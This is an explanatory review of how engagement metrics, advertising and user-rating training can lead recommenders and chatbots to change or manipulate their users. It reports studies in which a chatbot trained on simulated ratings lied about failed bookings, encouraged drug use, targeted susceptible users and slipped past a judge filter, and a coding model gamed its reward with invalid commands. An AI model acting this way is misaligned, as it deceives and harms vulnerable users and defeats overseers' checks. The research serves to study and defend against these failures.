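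How far this business rewards longer conversations depends on how advertisers pay. In simple terms:

ad revenue = users × answers per user × ads per answer × revenue per ad

Longer conversations raise the second factor, but the last factor varies widely from one conversation to another. OpenAI's help page for advertisers says they can pay for each thousand showings or for each click, and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. By the end of August, most campaigns were either paid for by the click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase. An hour of conversation about a break-up earns nothing from such a campaign if the person doesn't click, while two minutes about running shoes may earn several dollars. Time spent therefore raises ad revenue less directly for ChatGPT than for a feed that inserts an ad after every few videos. ChatGPT earns more from ads when people turn to it often,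 especially when they are about to buy something.

HH reportedly won because people came back to it daily, not because they stayed longer. OpenAI could therefore keep its pledge on time spent and still choose another model for the same reason. It has never promised to ignore return visits. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* treats them as evidence of usefulness, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents people's more frequent use of ChatGPT over time as a success.

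So the incentive remains, although this is not evidence that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers or that current models flatter people to bring them back.

### The argument over the business model

The best-known critic is Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the ad tests began, and explained why two days later in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*).

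SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig accepts that models are expensive to run and that ads can help pay for them. But people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thinks that building advertising on this "archive of human candor" creates a serious risk of manipulation (The Decoder, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*). She expects OpenAI to break its promises because its new source of revenue gives it "strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted by Tech Brew, 2026). Her proposed alternatives are subsidies from business customers, independent oversight bodies with real power over the use of data, and data cooperatives.

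This prediction doesn't depend on OpenAI having already broken a promise, but the company's record gives it some support. In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". He changed course after internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). According to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the promises on banner ads and personal data are likely to last at least for a while, but the one on time spent "looks harder to maintain".

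Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August, OpenAI had changed its detailed ad rules four times since March and had begun to allow some health and finance ads. This does not necessarily breach the January principles, which barred ads near conversations about health, because ads for health products can appear elsewhere. But rules that a company can change this often constrain it only weakly.

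OpenAI's main reply, made in August 2025 before the ads, was that its goals match those of its users, since people who find ChatGPT useful will subscribe for the long term. This is partly right, because a subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, so padding a conversation earns nothing. But someone who subscribes out of attachment also pays the same as someone who subscribes because the product works, and most users do not subscribe at all.

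Long conversations also cost money to serve. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing power at more than $9 billion. Without ads, each extra message from a free user only adds to OpenAI's expenses. With ads, if one answer in a thousand led to a $3 click, the average answer would bring in 0.3 cents, and prolonging a conversation would be profitable whenever the next answer cost less than that. Outsiders would need OpenAI's click rate and its cost per answer to know whether longer conversations are profitable. Costs don't seem to have made the company want less use so far, since it was seeking 5% more daily users before it had any ads to show them.

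The most technically detailed reply is that OpenAI selects ads separately from answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process. One system converts the conversation into search queries and numerical representations and looks for matching ads. A language model that interprets the conversation also nominates candidates. OpenAI then runs an auction that considers both the ad's relevance and the advertiser's bid. A separate system writes the answer.

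If OpenAI maintains this separation, advertisers cannot manipulate users by buying recommendations inside answers. But OpenAI could still choose, from several candidate models, the one whose users come back most often and therefore see the most ads. HH came out almost ten months before ChatGPT had any ads, so separating ads from answers would not have prevented its release.

### What outsiders can check

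Anyone whose account shows ads can see whether the ads are labelled and separate from the answers. Researchers can also study ads in bulk. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers, and Southern's August report used data from the company SE Ranking on how often ads appear in response to commercial prompts.

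Advertisers know little about where their ads appear. They cannot see the queries that OpenAI's software writes and matches ads against, and OpenAI does not plan to offer reports on individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). This secrecy helps protect users' privacy, as OpenAI promised, but it also prevents advertisers from using their own records to check whether ads appear beside sensitive conversations.

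The pledge on time spent is harder to verify than the rules on labelling, because it concerns decisions inside the company. A March update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August the company said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. The August announcement included neither the figures nor the definitions of those measures. Even good figures would not show that OpenAI was keeping the pledge, because the people who tried HH before its release were satisfied too. An auditor would need to see which measures OpenAI uses to decide whether to launch a new model, how the candidate models scored on them, and which candidates it turned down.

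## When does a system score better by changing its users?

A company that launches whichever version brings people back most often does not find out why they came back. The version may suit them better, or it may have changed what they want, even if nobody planned that. A system scores better by changing its users when the change raises later scores by more than it lowers early ones. Training or selection will favour the change only if some part of the process counts those later scores. Most research on this concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, articles or videos a person sees.

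### Better predictions or more predictable people

When a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can score better by predicting readers better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed this out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. On a news site, inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which changes the mix of readers. Individual readers may also change, because people tend to believe a story more after seeing it repeatedly.

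Such shifts can be useful. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so many of the crashes it predicts never happen, which is its purpose. The news site has a problem because its system changed readers when its designers wanted it to make better predictions.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

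The news site's recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. If training counts only the next click, this incentive can stay hidden, because the recommender gets no credit for having driven a reader away last week. A new training method can reveal the incentive even if the score stays the same. The recommender may still not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard.

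### A test with no people in it

To find out what reveals a hidden incentive, Krueger and colleagues built very simple "unit tests". In one of them, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero:

y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²), y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

The best prediction for both y₁ and y₂ is 0. But y₁ depends on a hidden switch, s, which is either 1 or 0. When s is 0, y₁ is always 0, so the learner can predict it perfectly. If the learner's prediction of y₂ is above 0.5, s is set to 0 for the next round. The learner can therefore make y₁ easy to predict later by predicting y₂ badly now.

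With honest predictions, the average squared error is σ² for y₁ and 1 for y₂. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ raises the error on y₂ to about 1.25 but removes the error on y₁ from the next round on. This lowers the total error per round whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, it falls from 2 to 1.25.

Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and the current error on y₂ is lowest when the prediction is 0.

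Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still trained only on its current error. But if a learner's prediction for y₂ happened to stay above 0.5, its total error was lower and the outer loop copied it. Large populations often failed the test because they were more likely to contain such an outlier. Shorter intervals also caused more failures because selection happened more often.

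The result can also occur without population-based training. In another unit test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, should always defect if it is set to ignore future rewards. Yet without any outer loop, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

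The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that predicts y₂ badly then makes the next round easier for another learner instead of itself, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

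Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users became more loyal to the site the more the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. However, population-based training changed users more only once accuracy passed 60%, and changed them less below that. Adding context swapping to population-based training did not significantly affect these changes. Krueger and colleagues believe the method does not suit this setting, because the copies of the user population become so different that the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another.

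### Seven sessions of clicks

A system's horizon is how far into the future its score counts consequences. To see why it matters, suppose a feed can show either varied content or content that narrows a user's interests to one topic. Varied content earns 0.5 clicks a session. Narrowing content earns 0.4 clicks a session for the first two sessions, while the user gets used to it, and 0.8 afterwards.

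| Sessions counted | Total clicks, varied | Total clicks, narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

A learner that looks one session ahead picks varied content, but an A/B test that adds up clicks over seven sessions favours the narrowing version by 37%.

Krueger and colleagues experimented with population-based training, so applying their result to companies' A/B tests is an inference. It is reasonable because an A/B test also selects versions by results that those versions have shaped. Each user normally keeps the same version throughout a test, as in Meta's seven-day tests of its characters, so if a version changes its users, their later clicks count towards its score. But the unit tests failed mostly with large populations and frequent selection, whereas a company may compare only a few versions, none of which changes people much.

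A proof about a related process partly supports this inference. A recommender can choose one video at a time but base each choice on the predicted length of the whole session, as YouTube did in 2016. The company records how long people actually watched, retrains the predictor and repeats the process, so the predictions come to include each video's effect on what people watch next. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that if the predictions are accurate enough, this loop converges on the behaviour that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. The relevant horizon is therefore the longest one in the metric, even if the software considers only one recommendation at a time. The proof covers retraining, not A/B testing, and assumes a stable environment, which real platforms do not have.

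### A recommender that plans ahead

Some platforms use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many recommendations. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender changing people's opinions or preferences to get more engagement from them later. In the paper's terms, user tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect preferences and would get more engagement by doing so. The recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

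In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing this user a right-wing post multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea for this effect from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

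If the factor were 1.1, showing one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one would reduce expected clicks by 0.3, but it would raise the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 40% to 44%. The recommender would make up the loss after eight more left-wing posts, so polarising the user would increase total clicks if done early in the sequence but not near the end.

Q-learning found this strategy. For left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on centrists, for whom the simulation included no polarisation effect. The strategy also carried over to simulated users who had not appeared in training.

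Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learner with a simple recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the sequence, then stuck with the most successful one. The simple recommender scored about as well. They find this worrying because the learner kept settling on tampering when a cruder method would have been enough. The result could also mean that a company would lose little by ruling out tampering. The comparison doesn't establish that, however, because the simple recommender would itself show a strong-left user about three right-wing posts during its random phase, polarising them somewhat.

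### Estimating the change before launch

If a company could predict how a new recommender would change people, it could reject a harmful one before release. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using records of what people saw and chose. They train a model to infer each person's current preferences from that history, then simulate how those preferences would develop under the new recommender. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but it learns from the data how preferences change.

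The company also has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes and instead name a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially problematic. One candidate is no change at all from a person's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, meaning the way preferences would develop if the person received random recommendations. They measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift by

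D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

where xₜ is the item the person chose at step t, uₜ is their preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. Each product is the value of the item according to those preferences. Suppose a feed has taught someone to love gambling clips, and a clip is worth 0.9 to them now but would have been worth 0.1 under random recommendations. That step adds 0.8 to D. The penalised version of training rewards items that people value now and would also have valued under the safe shifts.

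Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. If the users had held certain other preferences, their choices would have been more predictable, and a recommender could have got more engagement from them.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
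| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards content they would not have valued at the start. The one-step recommender pushed them in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon did not prevent the change.

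The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company probably would not, although the units are artificial. These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed. A company would have to train on a learned model of users instead. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty still prevented most of the unwanted change and reduced engagement by 14%.

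### Which changes are legitimate?

The safe-shift method flags any large departure from the baseline, including good ones. For example, a recommender can lead someone to discover jazz when random recommendations might never have done so. The numbers in the seven-session example would likewise be the same if the narrowing content had taught the user to enjoy chess.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) model a person whose preferences can change and a system that can influence them. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more of them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure therefore scores higher by converting him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Bob would then approve of the result, although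 he would have objected to it before he changed.

The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob is right. If the same numbers described, for example, a beginner who hates piano practice and later loves it, the influence might look desirable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Judging by a person's initial preferences can lock in views they would have outgrown. Judging by their final preferences leaves the system free to change them. The 2022 paper used natural shifts as the standard, which means the system can't help people improve beyond how they would have changed anyway.

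The most cautious rule allows an influence only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. For someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, the rule allows encouragement towards either career, because every version of that person considers staying stuck the worst outcome. In Bob's case, the rule requires the system to do nothing.

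Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, but it still rewards clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and erodes people's trust in the platform later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also let a recommender learn to form addictive habits in users.

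### What real users have shown

The main objection to this research is that the experiments used simulated people whose responses the researchers chose. Krueger and colleagues state that users change in their simulation because it was designed that way. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation effect into theirs, and Carroll and colleagues designed their 2022 simulation so that changing preferences would be rewarded. Such experiments can show that a given learner will find and use an opportunity to change people if one exists, but not that real people offer the same opportunity, or how large it is. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

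The objection is weaker against the unit tests, because their result doesn't depend on any theory of human behaviour. They show that adding a layer of selection can reveal an incentive that ordinary training had left hidden. How much this matters for a real product still depends on how far and how predictably its users can change. Experiments on language models raise a further question, because a chatbot writes its own replies rather than choosing from existing posts.

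*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that live experiments measure real behaviour but often run only briefly and under restrictions set by the platform.

One randomised experiment on a large short-video platform followed people for two months. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among people assigned to the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18% during the campaign week. The increase lasted several weeks after the boost ended.

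Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recommender learning about its users. On their account, it had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign showed them those videos, they responded, and the recommender kept showing them similar material. If this is right, the platform got better at predicting existing tastes and did not create new ones. New and existing tastes are hard to tell apart in usage data, because people with either will watch more.

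The experiment shows that a live recommender can turn a temporary intervention into a lasting rise in use, even when the intervention was meant to reduce it. It is not evidence that the recommender had learned to manipulate people. The reported effects are on app use, not sleep, though more late-night use may well mean less sleep.

Demonstrating user tampering on a live platform would be harder. Kasirzadeh and Evans define it by comparing a recommender with one trained in a world where recommendations don't change preferences, and nobody can create that world with real people. Researchers could get closer by randomly assigning people to different recommenders for several months and measuring their interests outside the app before and after. Even then, they would need access to the recommender's training to tell whether it had learned to cause any change or had caused it by accident.

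## Do language models learn to manipulate the users who rate them?

Language models have learned to manipulate users in simulations. A chatbot trained on ratings from simulated users learned to lie, to encourage dangerous choices, and to save its worst advice for the few users who would reward it. The evidence from real users is less direct. People sometimes give better ratings to conversations that may undermine their own judgement, and at least one commercial model has learned to dodge bad scores. Neither finding shows a deployed chatbot singling out vulnerable people.

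*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether training on user ratings teaches a chatbot to manipulate people.

### Training on simulated thumbs

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations, enough that a training run never had to reuse one. Another language model played the user and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a simulated user with a 60% chance of giving an 8 and a 40% chance of giving a 3 produced a score of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

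Out of every 160 conversations, the 10 rated best became thumbs-up examples and the 10 rated worst became thumbs-down examples. A training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the thumbs-up examples and less likely to give replies like the thumbs-down examples. The next round started with the updated chatbot. KTO doesn't need two competing replies to the same message, which suits companies because users normally rate one reply at a time.

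| Setting | Opening situations | What raised the user's ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | 12,800 | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To hide the failure, often by lying |
| Advice on a risky act | 25,600 | Having gone ahead and enjoyed it | To play down the risks |
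| Politics | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved properly almost everywhere, with some lapses in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it began giving harmful replies, which then grew more extreme. On the worst therapy topics, the share of conversations rated harmful reached 100% among users who rewarded such replies. The ratings came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. In one conversation, a simulated chef who had been clean since an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the chatbot called it a great idea.

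In the booking setting, the booking software always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user really wanted to go, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened.

The advice setting comes closest to the user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans studied in recommenders, because the chatbot earned higher ratings by changing what the user did. It told a simulated transplant patient, who was unsure about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful. The simulation made harmful choices like this pleasant in the short run, which raised the chatbot's ratings. Williams and colleagues call all these behaviours "feedback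 gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in what people want. None of these behaviours required a long horizon, since training counted only one or two of the chatbot's replies in each conversation.

The habits also spread between settings. A chatbot trained only to give advice on risky acts went on to lie consistently about bookings.

### Two users in a hundred

In these runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few, whom they call "gameable", rewarded approval of their harmful habit. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, like the memory commercial assistants keep, and the profiles of gameable users contained hints that they trusted the chatbot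 too much.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harm when talking to them and behaved normally with everyone else. For example, it responded differently to two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife, and wanted to stop. It praised the first Mateo's courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. The second Mateo's profile differed only in describing him as suggestible and convinced that the chatbot was infallible. The chatbot told him that his staff were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

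A simple calculation shows why training favours this split. Suppose that encouraging a bad decision raises the rating by g if the user is susceptible and lowers it by c otherwise, and that p is the probability that this user is susceptible. Encouragement pays on average when

p·g > (1 − p)·c

If g and c are equal, harmful advice scores better only when p is above one half. Without any information about the user, p is 0.02, so the chatbot scores better by giving good advice. A profile of the user can push p close to 1, and then harmful advice scores better.

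The chatbot can learn to target susceptible users even when their profiles do not mention gullibility. In another experiment, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the red group even faster. It had to guess who was susceptible from how the conversation went when both groups began with identical messages and no profile. When half of all users were susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

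### Why average-case tests miss it

Suppose an auditor reads randomly chosen conversations from a service where 2% of users are susceptible. The probability that n conversations include none of these users is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 conversations. The auditor would need to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one susceptible user. But the relevant conversations are only those in which a susceptible user asks about something risky. If that happens in one in fifty of susceptible users' conversations, the relevant ones make up 1 in 2,500 of the total. An auditor who reads 100 conversations then has a 96% chance of missing them all, and would need to read about 7,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

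Standard benchmarks are worse than a random audit at detecting manipulation because their prompts contain no user profile, so adding more prompts doesn't help. Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, all scored so that lower is better.

| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
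| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on a risky act | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users and the one that encouraged risky acts each scored slightly better on all three tests than before training.

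A company that suspected the problem could add users' profiles to the test prompts. In a discussion under their post about the work, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers guessed that this would produce much worse scores, and that running such tests on every user's stored memory would be affordable. They expected the tests to catch some of the harmful behaviour but probably not all. Outside auditors would find testing harder because they don't have the conversations the model was trained on. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) discusses measuring manipulation aimed specifically at vulnerable people.

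### Two safeguards that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of better and worse replies. Even when this material made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. It did bring the benchmark scores, where lower is better, well below the original model's, as the table shows. A company relying on those benchmarks would have become more confident in a chatbot that was still encouraging addiction.

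As a second safeguard, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round, so that a thumbs-up could not reward them. They tried several versions. One scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2, and another used rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best, and combining them brought little extra benefit.

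In the booking setting, filtering replaced an obvious lie with subtler steering. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that subtitles might be tiring. When the booking software failed, the original model mentioned a technical problem. After training on ratings, the chatbot invented a pass with dates and a price of $50, a lie the user would have discovered on arriving at the cinema. With the judge in place, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge let such replies through, although it had access to the error and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deception.

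Filtering failed differently in therapy and politics, where the judge removed most of the harmful examples but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies. The researchers tentatively suggest that it extrapolated from the examples that remained. Suppose a stern reply to a smoker is rated 4, a neutral one 6 and an indulgent one 7, and the judge allows all three. The more indulgent replies still get higher ratings, so the chatbot may learn to be even more indulgent, eventually giving replies that the judge would have rejected. If this is right, removing every harmful example from the training data isn't enough. Developers would also have to check that, among harmless replies, the slightly worse ones don't consistently get higher ratings.

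### What the chatbot wrote about its reasons

The researchers also asked the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before answering, which the chatbots had never done in training. They almost never dropped their harmful advice as a result. In the most extreme case, according to the profile, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, who had always opposed taking it. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, and one piece of reasoning included the sentence "The doctors are wrong, and I am right."

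In a few traces, the chatbot openly planned to exploit the user's dependence. Far more often, it presented the harmful advice as good for the user, which Williams and colleagues call motivated reasoning induced by reinforcement learning. The chatbot answered that recommending drug use was never excusable when asked about it in general terms.

These traces are poor evidence of a motive. Milder instructions had produced only vague reasoning, so the researchers told the chatbot to keep asking why it wanted its goal until it reached the root of its motivation, and a model given that instruction will write something dramatic. The traces are better evidence that reading a model's reasoning may not reveal a behaviour that ratings have trained into it, because the reasoning can change to fit the behaviour.

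### How much depends on the simulation?

The simulated users followed instructions. In conversations about overspending, for example, the model playing a susceptible user was told that this person would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. As with the simulated recommenders, this doesn't show how many real people would respond that way. Williams and colleagues also concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky acts to always turn out well.

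Their main reply is that a small susceptible minority is enough. In the post they add that the number of such users probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. This is persuasive for the largest services. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, that each sends 50 messages a month, that one message in fifty concerns a risky choice, and that users rate 0.1% of messages, roughly the rate of heart reactions that Han and colleagues found at Meta. A service with a million users would collect 20 relevant ratings a month, and one with a billion would collect 20,000. But the reply doesn't address the other rewards that real companies mix with user ratings, which may outweigh a signal from so few people.

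The chatbot may also have exploited quirks of the model playing the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes this problem in agents trained against simulated customers. When the simulated customer's replies varied little, the agent earned higher rewards in training but became worse at its task. In most of Williams and colleagues' settings, the same small model played both the chatbot and the user, so some of the chatbot's phrasing may have worked only on that model. But a false booking confirmation would also please a human until they found out it was false.

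The team repeated the training on three versions of Google's Gemma 2, and these models also learned to exploit the ratings. The largest has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, which weakens the objection that only small models behave this way. But all of these models are small by current standards. A more capable model might resist better because of stronger safety training, or might be better at recognising susceptible users, and these experiments can't show which.

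We also learn little from them about long conversations. In exploratory runs that counted up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than runs with one or two. Multi-turn training has improved since. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents over whole conversations with simulated users and found that they could do even better with real people, who naturally offered helpful guidance. Those agents were learning useful skills, but the result makes it harder to assume that a habit learned in simulation will disappear with real people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that evaluate every reply from their own point of view, and also cites work in which a judge scores each turn to reduce deception. Given the booking results, it would be worth testing whether models learn to get round that judge too.

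### Evidence from real people

Williams and colleagues did not train on real users, partly because doing so in these settings could be unethical. They point instead to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower than in the therapy setting, and the raters were outside evaluators the model had no information about. Williams and colleagues argue that ordinary users should be easier to game, because a chatbot with a memory can adapt to each of them.

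*RLHS* (2025) attributes the problem to the timing of the rating. When an AI system advised people on a choice, the ratings they gave at the end of the conversation often misrepresented how well the advice would serve them, and training on those ratings made the system worse for its users. The paper proposes simulating the likely consequences of the advice and showing them to raters before they rate it. In an online study, participants advised by a model trained this way did better on an objective measure and were also more satisfied. Showing raters the consequences first would also remove the reward for a false booking confirmation, if the simulation were accurate.

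The best evidence that real ratings contain the harmful incentive comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their beliefs or replacing their own judgement, received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. This supports the assumption that Williams and colleagues had to build into their simulation. But that potential may not explain the higher ratings, since people may rate intimate conversations more warmly whatever the chatbot writes. The comparison also doesn't show what any model learned from the ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour directly, in experiments in the United States, Britain and India.

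A commercial coding model trained on live use has learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* explains that the company at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Both habits resemble that of the booking assistant that kept asking for details after its tool had failed, though neither manipulated anyone's beliefs.

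Users can also exploit the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from people with no special access could make a model spread false information to other users. This fits the argument that the absolute number of ratings matters more than their share. It also means that a harmful pattern in the ratings may be deliberate.

Williams and colleagues also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai, and the researchers thought the published screenshots resembled the output of their own trained models. They suggest that Chai's engagement training could have caused this behaviour by counteracting the model's safety training. That is possible, but a model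 with weak safety training could have written similar messages while playing an intense romantic or emotional role, without any training on users' reactions.

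## What happens to content when reach is the target?

A chatbot's reply goes to one person, but a post, advertisement or campaign message has to appeal to many, usually through a ranked feed. Feeds that rank by predicted engagement give more reach to angry and hostile posts, including political ones that readers say they would rather not see. Models trained to write for an audience get more approval from it, but in most tests they also make more unsupported claims. Researchers have found small effects or none on readers' political attitudes.

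### Why a long session can mislead

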